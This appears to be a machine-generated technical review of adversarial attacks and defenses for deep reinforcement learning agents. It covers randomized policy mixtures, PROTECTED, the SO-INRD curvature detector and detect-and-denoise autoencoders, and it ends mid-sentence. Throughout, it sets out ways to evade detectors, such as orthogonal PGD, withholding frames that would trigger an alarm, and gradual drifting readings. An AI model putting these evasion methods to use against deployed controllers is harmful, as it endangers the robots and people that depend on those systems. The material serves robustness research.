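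Frequent draws are a disadvantage when errors accumulate. Suppose a collision ended the route and an attacker used A throughout. A robot that draws at every pillar would have an even chance of colliding at each one, so it would score one point on average. A robot that had secretly drawn once for the whole route would still average 50. Some policies may not work at all with frequent switching. For example, two walking gaits can each be stable, but a robot that alternates between them at every step can still fall.

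EOT, the usual tool against randomness, can fail against a mixture of a few very different policies. The gradient points toward shifting the pillar right for half of the draws and left for the other half, so the average is close to zero and the search stalls, although A and B would each halve the robot's return. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found this kind of weakness in attacks on randomly chosen classifiers and introduced an alternative called ARC. ARC goes through the classifiers one at a time, adjusts the perturbation to fool each, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a later version, ARC-R, is stronger than both the original and the averaging attacks.

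### Noise in the weights

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, tested a defense based on NoisyNet, a type of network designed to help agents explore. Its weights are

$$\theta=\mu+\Sigma\odot\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero, $\mu$ contains the average weights, and $\Sigma$ sets the strength of the noise for each weight. Training adjusts both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Behzadan and Munir expected better exploration to produce a more robust policy, and random weights to make it harder to transfer attacks from one network to another.

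The experiments compared deep Q-networks trained with and without the noise on three Atari games, including Enduro and Assault. The attacks used the fast gradient sign method and changed each pixel by at most 1/255. One attacker had full access to the network, and another computed its perturbations on a replica. The noisy agents lost less performance than the ordinary ones under both attacks in all three games.

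Both attacks took a single gradient step. Behzadan and Munir do not report averaging over the noise or say whether it was still on when the attacks ran. If it was off, the agent was an ordinary fixed network, so PGD with many steps would be the obvious stronger test. If it was on, an attacker could apply EOT to random draws of the weights. Averaging should work better here than in the pillar example if the noise is small enough that different draws behave alike. An attacker without access to the weights could average over several noisy replicas. The randomness may also be slight, because $\Sigma$ is trained to improve performance in the game, and training can shrink the noise if that helps.

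Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on this defense. The original test is inconclusive, and the lack of a known break is not evidence of robustness.

### Ensembles with different members

An ensemble combines several policies. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), designers can train the members from different random seeds or on different sequences of tasks, and combine them using a majority vote, a weighted average or a controller that chooses among them. If the vote or average is fixed, an attacker with full access can see how it works and treat the whole ensemble as one large policy.

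Some ensembles have been tested only against oblivious attacks. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of three input filters and fed the result to a driving policy. In a highway simulation, this raised the average reward under attack from 5.87 to 18.38, compared with 30.63 without an attack. They computed a one-step attack on the undefended policy. An attacker could have computed the gradient through all three filters, averaging over the noise that one of them adds.

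*SUB-PLAY* (2024) tests a policy ensemble against an adaptive attacker. The victims are predators in a pursuit game, and the attacker trains the prey to move in ways that disrupt them. The defender keeps a pool of policies and picks from it for each deployment. When the attacker could train against the whole pool, the attack lost less than 0.3% of its effect in all 30 settings. When the attacker had access to only a third of the pool, the attack lost 13% of its effect on average and 43% at most, though it became slightly more effective in four settings.

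The attacker broke the ensemble when it knew all the members, and keeping most of them secret helped only moderately. The pool seems to have consisted of three policies that differed only in their random seeds. Such policies probably share many weaknesses, which would let a single attack, like perturbation C, work on all of them. *SUB-PLAY* recommends more varied pools that the defender updates from time to time, but does not test them.

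Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, deliberately chose members that behave differently. Their agents control two radio links that share four channels. In each time slot, each link picks a channel and a power level, and the reward is the combined data rate. The attacker, a deep Q-network, controls a jammer that can block two channels at once, so it changes the true state of the environment instead of the observation. It does not know the victims' weights, but it overhears their data rate and sometimes stops jamming to listen for the channels in use. After training for 20,000 slots, it cut the rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5.

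Retraining the victims under attack was not enough alone, because they eventually learned to stop transmitting. Wang and colleagues therefore saved 72 versions of the network during retraining. For each version, they counted how often the links moved from one channel to another after a given reward, and they kept eight whose patterns overlapped least with the others. The links then used these eight in a fixed order, for about 90,000 slots each, and continued to train between reloads. The average data rate rose to more than 5.

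The jammer kept learning while the versions changed, so it trained against the complete defense. But Wang and colleagues did not design it for the rotation, and its single network had to adapt after every change. The versions came in a fixed order, and each reload restored the same saved weights. An attacker could train eight jammers, identify the current version from the channels it uses, and load the matching jammer.

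The jammer may also have failed because of how it was trained. Each version stayed in use more than four times as long as the jammer had needed to learn to attack the original victims, but by then its exploration had dropped to a low fixed rate, which may have slowed its search for new tactics. In one run, the jammer's network got stuck in a poor strategy and rarely chose the victims' channels. The test is inconclusive, and no attack designed for this rotation seems to have been published.

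### PROTECTED: switching between episodes

In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train several robot controllers and let the agent switch between them as it learns which ones do well. Their method, PROTECTED, aims to avoid the usual tradeoff in which a controller trained for the worst attack performs poorly when the attack is weak or absent.

Training builds the set one policy at a time. A new policy is worth adding if it outperforms every mixture of the existing ones under some attack. To find such a policy, the program trains each candidate together with an attacker that maximizes the candidate's advantage over the best existing policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the exact version of this procedure ends with a finite set that contains a nearly optimal reply to every attack. They also construct problems with only two states and two actions in which any set of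 fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, falls at least a quarter of a point short of the best return under some attack. With 20 steps, $2^H$ is over a million.

In deployment, the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. The probability of drawing policy $\pi$ in episode $t+1$ is

$$\omega^{t+1}(\pi)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R^{s}(\pi)\Big),\qquad \hat R^{s}(\pi)=\begin{cases}R^{s}/\omega^{s}(\pi)&\text{if the agent used }\pi\text{ in episode }s\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

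Here $R^s$ is the return in episode $s$, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the probabilities change. Dividing by $\omega^s(\pi)$ compensates for the agent trying some policies less often than others. The rule comes from EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the chosen option's result.

Liu and colleagues also describe how an attacker who knows the complete set should choose a fixed attack $\nu$:

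$$\min_{\nu}\;\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big]$$

where $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$. The maximum is there because the agent will eventually find its best reply. Against perturbation A, for example, the delivery robot learns to go right and earns 100 again, so the attacker should choose C. This is an attack optimized against the whole mixture. Liu and colleagues presumably used it when they trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers, although their description of the experiments does not repeat it. They report the strongest of 108 trained attackers.

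The table gives the average return under PA-AD. WocaR was the strongest earlier defense in this comparison. For the middle column, Liu and colleagues used the same rule to switch among ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR.

| Robot | WocaR alone | Three earlier defenses with switching | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2579 | 2627 | 2896 |
| Walker2d | 2722 | 3158 | 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4269 | 4328 | 4411 |
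| Ant | 3164 | 3246 | 4312 |

Switching among the earlier defenses added little, except on Walker2d. Most of PROTECTED's advantage therefore seems to come from its policies rather than from how it chooses among them. Some of the advantage also comes from more reliable training. The figures for single defenses and for PROTECTED are medians of 21 trained agents, but the best WocaR agents did slightly better under PA-AD than the best PROTECTED agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

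The returns may also be too high. Andam and colleagues ran a much larger search and found far lower returns for WocaR on the first three robots, and nobody seems to have tested PROTECTED with a search that large.

### What the regret guarantee covers

PROTECTED comes with a guarantee about regret, which compares the agent with the best single policy in its set $\tilde\Pi$. If the attacker uses $\nu^t$ in episode $t$ and the agent uses $\pi^t$, the regret after $T$ episodes is

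$$\max_{\pi\in\tilde\Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big]$$

With $K$ policies and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

For five policies, this is 20% of the highest possible return after 800 episodes and falls to 5% only after about 12,900. In the experiments, the agent found its best policy against a fixed attacker within 800 episodes.

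The comparison covers only policies in the set, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against all possible policies. An attacker that always shows the same meaningless observation can force the agent to search blindly for one good action sequence among $2^H$.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker changes tactics between episodes, as long as it chooses each perturbation without knowing which policy the robot has drawn for that episode. Under each of the three perturbations, the mean of the delivery robot's two policies' returns is at least 40, so the better policy over a whole run also averages at least 40. The robot falls short of that policy by no more than its regret.

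A robot can have low regret and still fail many times in a row. If the attacker uses A for 500 episodes and then B for 500, a robot that always goes right earns 100 per episode before the change and 0 after it, or 50 on average. Always going left would also have averaged 50, so the robot has zero regret despite failing in 500 consecutive episodes. PROTECTED's rule gives old episodes as much weight as new ones, so it can be slow to abandon a policy that did well for a long time.

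The meaning of regret also changes if the attacker reacts to the agent. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that ordinary regret then has no natural interpretation, because it assumes that the attacks would have been the same whatever the agent did. For example, an attacker might use C forever if the robot goes left in the first episode, but never attack if it goes right. A robot that goes left first earns 40 in every episode. Its ordinary regret is zero, since both policies earn 40 under C, but going right from the beginning would have earned 100 per episode.

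Policy regret measures this loss by comparing the agent's result with what it would have achieved by using another policy from the start, taking into account how the attacker would have responded. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks to zero against every such attacker. A guarantee is possible if the attacker remembers only a limited number of past choices. The agent then keeps each choice for a batch of rounds, and with a fixed number of options, average policy regret over $T$ rounds falls as $T^{-1/3}$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes the same assumption for agents that act over many steps, with an attacker whose behavior depends only on the agent's last $m$ policies.

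Low policy regret may mean little, because it measures performance only against the best single fixed policy. If the attacker recognizes whichever policy the delivery robot settles on, the best fixed policy earns 0. The attacker can also recognize a policy more easily the longer the robot keeps it.

An attacker could also react within an episode. Liu and colleagues model an attacker who sees the true state but does not remember the agent's earlier actions. PROTECTED draws a policy only once per episode, so an attacker who does remember them might identify the policy from the robot's gait and switch to a perturbation tailored to it. The regret guarantee would not cover this attacker, because it assumes that the attacker's rule for the episode does not depend on such clues.

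Liu and colleagues tested changing attacks by turning PA-AD on and off against the Ant robot, at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED earned more reward on average than PA-ATLA and WocaR, and its probabilities shifted after the changes. But the timing of the attacks did not depend on what the agent did. In a harder test, the attacker would wait until the agent had settled on one policy and then launch the attack that hurts that policy most. No published test of PROTECTED seems to include such an attacker.

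### An attacker with a growing record

*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, October 2026) tested an attacker who learns while a power grid's defense varies. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from measurements and check them for inconsistencies. An attacker who knows the grid's physical properties can falsify the measurements without creating inconsistencies. The defense changes the electrical reactance of some lines so that the attacker's model of the grid becomes outdated. A generative model generates five sets of changes for each operating condition, and the operator can use the highest-rated set or pick one at random.

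In a simulated grid with 118 nodes, the check caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker kept using the old model of the grid, at a false positive rate of 5%. Xiao and Weng then let the attacker train an autoencoder on measurements recorded while the defense was changing. As the record grew, the detection rate fell for every version of the defense. It fell fastest when an optimizer picked a single plan for each condition, and more slowly when the operator chose at random among the generated plans, because the random variation delayed the attacker's learning.

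These defenses do not use reinforcement learning policies, but the same experiment would work for PROTECTED or the rotating radio links. It would measure return against the number of episodes the attacker has observed. Xiao and Weng had their attacker learn from all the measurements together, and left attackers that recognize recurring configurations to future work.

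## A detector based on the curvature of the policy's loss

A detector flags observations that seem to have been attacked. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked observations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. An attacker who knows about the detector has to change the agent's action without being flagged, and finding a perturbation that does both is difficult.

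### Comparing each frame with a prediction

Successive frames of a game are usually similar, so a defender can predict what the agent should see next. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's own actions. The policy $\pi$ then processes both the real frame $x_t$ and the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$. The detector raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold $H$:

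$$\big\|\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)-\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{x}_t)\big\|_1>H$$

After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. On five Atari games, with an attacker that changed each pixel by at most 0.003, this method compared favorably with three detectors taken from image classification. Agents also kept much of their score when the attacker altered a large share of the frames.

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the defense. The attacker may perturb the earlier frames too, but they expect this to do little harm, because each perturbation is designed to fool the policy and not the predictor. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both. They reply that such an attacker would have to start several frames early, which makes the attack easier to spot. The attacker might also make the predictor output a frame that misleads the policy, but Lin and colleagues knew of no predictor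 that could do this.

A much simpler attack was enough. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. They averaged the policy's gradients over frames from a recorded game and moved each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of the average's sign. In Pong, an agent with their reimplementation of the frame-prediction defense scored 21 when the attacker computed a new one-step perturbation for every frame, but −21 under the fixed perturbation, the same as without a defense.

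Tekgul and Marchal broke the defense on Pong with an oblivious attack, meaning that they did not design the perturbation to fool the predictor. The attack probably succeeded because the predictor received the same pattern in every earlier frame and carried its effect into the prediction, so the predicted and actual frames misled the policy in the same way. On Freeway, the defended agent still scored 20.9, down from 32 without an attack, but its score fell to 0 when the limit rose to 0.05.

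### Measuring how the loss bends

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, introduced a detector that needs only the current frame. For any action $a$, define the loss

$$J_a(s)=-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

which is small when the policy is confident in that action. Given a frame $s_0$ with favorite action $a^*$, the detector computes the gradient of $J_{a^*}$, takes a small step $\eta$ along the gradient's sign, and compares the new loss with the loss that a straight line would predict:

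$$\mathcal{L}(s_0)=J_{a^*}(s_0+\eta)-\big[J_{a^*}(s_0)+\nabla J_{a^*}(s_0)\cdot\eta\big],\qquad \eta=\epsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J_{a^*}(s_0))}{\|\nabla J_{a^*}(s_0)\|_2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the detector's step and is not the attacker's budget. If the loss is a straight line, $\mathcal{L}$ is zero. If the loss bends downward and rises less than the gradient predicts, $\mathcal{L}$ is negative. Suppose the loss for the car's chosen braking force is 0.10 at the displayed distance, and the gradient predicts a loss of 0.30 after the step. If the actual loss after the step is 0.26, then $\mathcal{L}=-0.04$.

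To set the alarm, the defender runs the agent without an attack and records the mean $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values. The detector then flags a frame if

$$|\mathcal{L}(s)-\bar{\mathcal{L}}|>t\,\sigma$$

with $t$ chosen to give the desired false positive rate, 1% in the main tests. If the car's clean readings have a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and $t$ is 3, the detector flags values above −0.01 and values below −0.07.

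The method, second-order identification of non-robust directions (SO-INRD), requires one gradient and two evaluations of the policy per frame. Measuring the curvature in every direction would require the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that has about 800 million entries for the usual Atari input of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels.

A simpler version, FO-INRD, adds random noise to the frame and measures how much the loss changes. If the loss were linear over the range of the noise, the average change would be zero for both clean and attacked frames. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found clearly different averages, which led them to examine the curvature.

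### Why attacked frames should bend less

Their explanation starts from how an attacker finds a perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants the policy to choose action $b$ and minimizes

$$f(s)=J_b(s)+D(s)$$

where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the true frame. At a local minimum, $f$ can't bend downward in any direction. Let $v$ be the direction, of length 1, in which $J_b$ bends downward most, $\lambda_{\min}$ its curvature there, and $c$ the largest curvature of $D$. Then

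$$0\le v^{\top}\nabla^2 f\,v=v^{\top}\nabla^2J_b\,v+v^{\top}\nabla^2D\,v\le\lambda_{\min}+c$$

so $\lambda_{\min}\ge -c$. If the loss still bent sharply downward, the attacker could gain by moving a little further, and the search would not have stopped there. Clean frames have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the frames. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that $\mathcal{L}$ was generally negative on clean frames and higher on attacked ones, as the argument predicts.

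The detection rates fit the argument less well. The fast gradient sign method takes one step and rarely ends at a local minimum, yet SO-INRD detected at least 99.4% of its perturbations in each of seven Atari games. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack does minimize a sum like $f$, to find the smallest change that alters the output, but SO-INRD detected only 71.3% to 98.8% of its perturbations. Perhaps these were harder to detect because small perturbations leave a frame more like a clean one.

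The inequality also has a problem if the agents used the usual Atari network, whose units output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. The network's scores are then linear in the frame until some unit switches on or off. If a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as is usual, $J_a$ never bends downward between these switches, so the curvature $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero or positive for both clean and attacked frames. A negative $\mathcal{L}$ must then come from units that switch along the detector's step. The statistic may still separate clean and attacked frames, but the inequality would not explain why.

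### Three attacks that account for the detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector, SO-INRD, against adaptive attacks, starting with feature matching, which makes the policy's output scores resemble those for a clean frame where the policy takes a different action. They used up to 1,000 steps of PGD and several step sizes. They also ran the attack on an older detector, which measures how scores change under noise and which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken on image classifiers. The older detector's true positive rate fell below 2% in all six games tested, but SO-INRD caught 86% to 99% of the attacked frames.

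Feature matching is poorly suited to attacking SO-INRD. It controls the scores at one point, but the detector measures how the loss changes around that point, and the loss can curve very differently around two frames with identical scores. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, SO-INRD detected feature matching more often than it detected the oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack.

Next, they added the detector's statistic to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

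$$\min_{s'}\;c\,J(s')+\|s'-s\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(s')$$

Here $J$ is the attack's loss for changing the action, and the weights $c$ and $\lambda$ balance the three goals. Since $\mathcal{L}$ contains the sign of a gradient, they used BPDA to differentiate it. They also tried dropping the sign to make the objective smooth, but this worked significantly worse. They searched over learning rates, weights and confidence settings, with up to 30,000 steps per attack.

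The table gives SO-INRD's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Game | Carlini-Wagner, oblivious | Feature matching | Carlini-Wagner with detector term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 95.5% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 98.8% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | not reported | 71.2% |
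| Robotank | 71.3% | 89.8% | 65.7% |

Across the seven games, the average share of attacked frames that went undetected rose from about 15% to 37%. FO-INRD uses random noise, so Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attacked it with EOT, averaging over 50 draws. FO-INRD's average true positive rate fell from 55% to 33%, and in Robotank it was below 10%.

### Does the detector remain effective?

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen conclude that SO-INRD "remains effective" against an attacker who knows about it. They cite the inequality above as evidence of a fundamental tradeoff between changing the action and keeping $\mathcal{L}$ low. But the inequality applies to an attacker who minimizes $J_b+D$. Once the attacker adds $\lambda\mathcal{L}$, a minimum requires only that the whole sum not curve downward there. $J_b$ itself can curve downward as sharply as on a clean frame if the added term curves upward enough to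 compensate.

The attack's objective also does not match the alarm. It rewards ever lower values of $\mathcal{L}$, although the detector flags values that are too low as well as values that are too high. In the car example, the objective prefers −0.08 to −0.04, but −0.08 causes an alarm. A better penalty would be

$$h(s')=\max\big(0,\;|\mathcal{L}(s')-\bar{\mathcal{L}}|-t\sigma\big)$$

which is zero whenever the frame would pass.

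Adding the terms together causes further trouble. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe how an attack can use up its budget on fooling the detector far more than necessary while the classifier still gives the right answer. The best weight $\lambda$ may also change during the search, so trying many fixed values may not help. They therefore work on one goal at a time. Applied to SO-INRD, with $b$ as the target action and $\alpha$ as the step size, their method would be

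$$s'\leftarrow\begin{cases}s'-\alpha\nabla J_b(s')&\text{if the policy does not yet choose }b\\s'-\alpha\nabla h(s')&\text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

with each step pulled back inside the budget. A variant removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. Against four detectors for image classifiers, the original evaluations had reported attack success of 13% or less. At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 0.01, Bryniarski and colleagues raised this to at least 83% for each of them.

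BPDA may also have weakened the search. Tramèr and colleagues warn that it works only for functions that are already almost differentiable, whereas the sign of a gradient changes abruptly. They attacked another image detector, whose inventors had combined four loss terms and used BPDA to attack it. They produced an image that was misclassified with high confidence, mixed it with the clean image in varying proportions, and used binary search to look for a mixture that was still misclassified but passed the detector. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections. The same search on game frames would need no gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, though a suitable mixture might not exist for every frame.

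Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that perturbations that were harder to detect changed the agent's action less often. They considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%, so the 38.1% for Seaquest applies to an attacker who keeps at least 90% of the original impact. An attacker who accepts a smaller impact might evade detection much more often.

It is unknown how much attack success an attacker would have to give up to evade SO-INRD, but the loss can be small. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss for a detector that judges sets of images together. When the attack gave little weight to evasion, every image fooled the classifier and the detector caught 20% of sets of 300 images. With more weight on evasion, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%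 of the sets. At the highest weight, 58% of the images fooled the classifier and the detector caught 0.3% of the sets. Changing 58% of an agent's actions may be enough for an attacker, since a few mistakes at the right moments can lose a game.

The adaptive attack partially broke SO-INRD, most clearly in Alien and Seaquest. The search had flaws, so a better attack within the same limits would probably lower the true positive rates further.

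### From single frames to whole episodes

All these rates apply to single frames. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen do not report the return of an agent that uses the detector or specify what the agent should do after an alarm.

Suppose an attacker alters ten frames of a Seaquest game with the adaptive attack, and the detector's results are independent from frame to frame. The chance that all ten escape is

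$$(1-0.381)^{10}\approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%. For the oblivious attack it is about three in a million. By this measure the detector still seems strong, but a clean episode of 1,000 frames produces

$$1000\times 0.01=10$$

false alarms on average. Only about four clean episodes in 100,000 would have none. If the attacker alters ten frames in an episode of this length, the detector raises about four correct alarms and ten false ones.

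The independence assumption favors the detector, because successive frames resemble each other and will often get the same result. If the results for the ten attacked frames always agreed, all ten would escape detection 61.9% of the time. The average of ten false alarms doesn't depend on independence, but the alarms may come in bursts.

A defender can reduce false alarms by reporting an attack only when the detector flags several frames in a short period. Suppose the detector divides the game into blocks of ten frames and reports an attack when it flags at least three frames in a block. If the results for different frames are independent, about 1% of clean 1,000-frame episodes produce a false report, and the detector reports an attack on all ten frames of one block 80% of the time. But an attacker who knows the rule can alter one frame in each of ten blocks instead, which lowers the chance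 of any report across those blocks to about 1.4%.

SO-INRD uses no random numbers or secrets, so an attacker with full access can do better still by computing $\mathcal{L}$ for each altered frame before displaying it. If the altered frame would cause an alarm, the attacker shows the true frame instead. The 38.1% is then the share of altered frames that the attacker has to withhold, not the risk of being caught. If 90% of the altered frames change the action and 61.9% escape the detector, at least 51.9% do both. The check is quick, but a search with thousands of steps is too slow for a live game. In the Pong setup that Tekgul and Marchal measured, the attacker has about 16 milliseconds between frames. A live attacker would need a faster search or perturbations prepared in advance.

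### What an alarm should trigger

If the agent stops playing at the first alarm, the 0.8% chance of escape matters, but false alarms would also end almost every clean game of 1,000 frames. Tekgul and Marchal propose suspending the episode, and use a detector that collects evidence over a longer period. It records how often each action follows each other action in clean games, and raises an alarm if the pattern in the current game stays unusual over a window of many steps. In Pong, with a 200-step window, it detected all five attacks they tried without a false alarm.

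Tekgul and Marchal do not count a suspended game as a loss, so by their measure the agent lost no games. But an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from playing still succeeds when the game is suspended. Tekgul and Marchal also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the detector could attack less often to avoid it, though this would make the attack less effective.

Another response is to replace a single decision. Lin and colleagues use the predicted frame, and a detector for driving agents in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* discards decisions that deviate from the normal driving pattern. Ten false alarms in 1,000 frames then do little harm if the replacement action is safe. The damage from an attack depends on how many of the ten attacked frames go undetected, which is about six for the adaptive attack in Seaquest, and on how much reward the agent loses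 at those moments. It hardly depends on the chance that all ten go undetected.

A human supervisor would need far fewer false alarms. At 15 decisions per second, a common rate for Atari agents, a false positive rate of 1% produces a false alarm about every seven seconds. In a study of agents that manage electricity use, *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) warns that people may ignore a detector with many false positives. Its experiments also support judging observations together, because attacked observations showed clear statistical differences over a time series. An attack with a smaller budget passed one such test but did less damage.

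Nobody appears to have published a later attack on SO-INRD. The 2026 study *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested whether two other detectors could catch its attacks on Atari agents, using 1,000 attacked frames per method.

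## A detect-and-denoise defense whose adaptive test was too weak

A walking robot would fall over if it stopped whenever a detector flagged a suspicious observation, so it needs a substitute for that observation. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) give the policy an estimate of the true observation. They also ran adaptive attacks on this defense, but in more than half of their tests the adaptive attack did less damage than the oblivious one. Since an informed attacker can always use the oblivious attack, these results suggest that the adaptive attacks were too weak.

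### Two autoencoders and an unchanged policy

The defense consists of a detector and a denoiser, both recurrent variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder compresses each observation into a short, partly random code and reconstructs the observation from that code, so the same observation gives a slightly different reconstruction each time. A recurrent network also carries a memory from one step to the next, so earlier observations affect the reconstruction too.

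The detector reconstructs ordinary observations well and unusual ones badly. Its error $e(o)$ is the largest difference between any number in the observation and its reconstruction:

$$e(o)=\|\text{det}(o)-o\|_\infty$$

If the error exceeds a threshold $C$, the denoiser takes over:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi(o_t)&\text{if }e(o_t)\le C\\ \pi(\text{den}(o_t))&\text{if }e(o_t)>C\end{cases}$$

Suppose the truck is 20 meters away and the attacker displays 20.5. If the detector reconstructs 20.1 from the recent readings and the threshold is 0.2, the alarm goes off. The denoiser might then estimate 20.05, and the car brakes for that distance.

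To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded the robot in normal operation, computed perturbations for the recorded observations, and taught the network to undo them. Using recordings avoids running the robot under attack, which could damage real hardware. An extra loss term favors estimates that lead the policy to its original action.

### Four attacks that ignore the defense

The experiments cover five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy alongside a critic. Most of the attacks are familiar. The "opposite" attack changes the policy's action as much as possible, and the Q-function attack looks for an action with a low estimated value. The "optimal" attack is SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary. In the "enchanting" attack, a planner searches for a sequence of harmful actions, and the attacker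 looks for an observation that induces the first one. The planner then starts again at the next step.

All four attack only when the estimated value of the current state is below a threshold. Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold to make the attacks strong while using few perturbations.

The defense did well against the oblivious versions of the attacks. On HalfCheetah with TD3, for example, the learned adversary reduced the undefended agent's return from 9790 to 1017, while the defended agent earned 8174. The detector missed at most 8% of the attacked observations. The denoiser's estimates were off by an average of 0.02 to 0.06 per number in the observation, with attack budgets of 0.075 to 0.15. Without an attack, the defended agents kept at least 91% of their return.

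Xiong and colleagues also compared their defense with ATLA. Their lowest return was higher than ATLA's for five of the ten agents. The comparison gave their defense an advantage, because the oblivious attacks did not take either of its autoencoders into account. ATLA has no separate component, so an attack on an ATLA policy already targets the complete system.

### What the adaptive attacks optimized

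For the adaptive test, Xiong and colleagues made three changes. They treated the denoiser and the policy as one function, $\pi(\text{den}(o))$, and attacked that. They added the detector's error to the loss of the three attacks that search for each perturbation directly. Finally, they trained the learned adversary again with the defense in place. As the main text describes it, the new opposite attack amounts to

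$$\max_{\hat{o}\in B(o)}\;D\big(\pi(\text{den}(o)),\,\pi(\text{den}(\hat{o}))\big)-\lambda\,e(\hat{o})$$

where $D$ measures the change in the action, and $\lambda$ is the weight on avoiding an alarm.

The two terms work against each other. The first matters only if the alarm goes off, since otherwise the denoiser's output never reaches the policy, but the second favors readings that don't set off the alarm. Suppose the attacker finds a reading of 20.15 meters that the denoiser would turn into 21. If the alarm doesn't go off, the policy receives 20.15 and brakes almost correctly.

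A better attack would treat the two cases separately and use whichever does more harm:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{o}\in B(o),\;e(\hat{o})\le C}H\big(\pi(\hat{o})\big),\;\;\max_{\hat{o}\in B(o),\;e(\hat{o})>C}H\big(\pi(\text{den}(\hat{o}))\big)\Big\}$$

Here $H$ is the harm an action does. No single perturbation has to fool the detector, the denoiser, and the policy. In the first case, the attacker has to get past the detector and mislead the policy, and the denoiser is irrelevant. In the second, the attacker lets the detector flag the observation and looks for one that the denoiser corrects badly.

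The main text of Xiong and colleagues' paper says that the adaptive attack should decrease the detector's error, but the formal definition in the appendix maximizes it. This may be only a slip in the notation. If the experiments followed the formula, the adaptive attacks were trying to trigger the detector, which the oblivious attacks already did at least 92% of the time. Neither version searches for an observation that passes the detector and misleads the policy directly.

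The appendix mentions no averaging over the autoencoders' random draws, although Xiong and colleagues name this randomness as the first obstacle for the attacker. EOT had been the standard remedy since 2018, and it is easy to apply here. A variational autoencoder usually computes its code as

$$z=\mu(o)+\sigma(o)\odot\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

so the attacker can draw several values of $\xi$, differentiate through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each, and average the gradients. Another option is to set $\xi$ to zero while computing the gradient and use the real, random defense to test the result.

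Nor does the appendix mention carrying gradients through the memory from one step to the next. An attack that ignores this link can't prepare the detector for a later false reading. On the car, an attacker might add 5 centimeters to the first reading, 10 to the second, and so on up to the budget of half a meter. Each reading would fit the ones before it, so the detector might accept an error of half a meter that would have caused an alarm if it had appeared suddenly. To find such a sequence by gradient, the attacker has to optimize several observations together:

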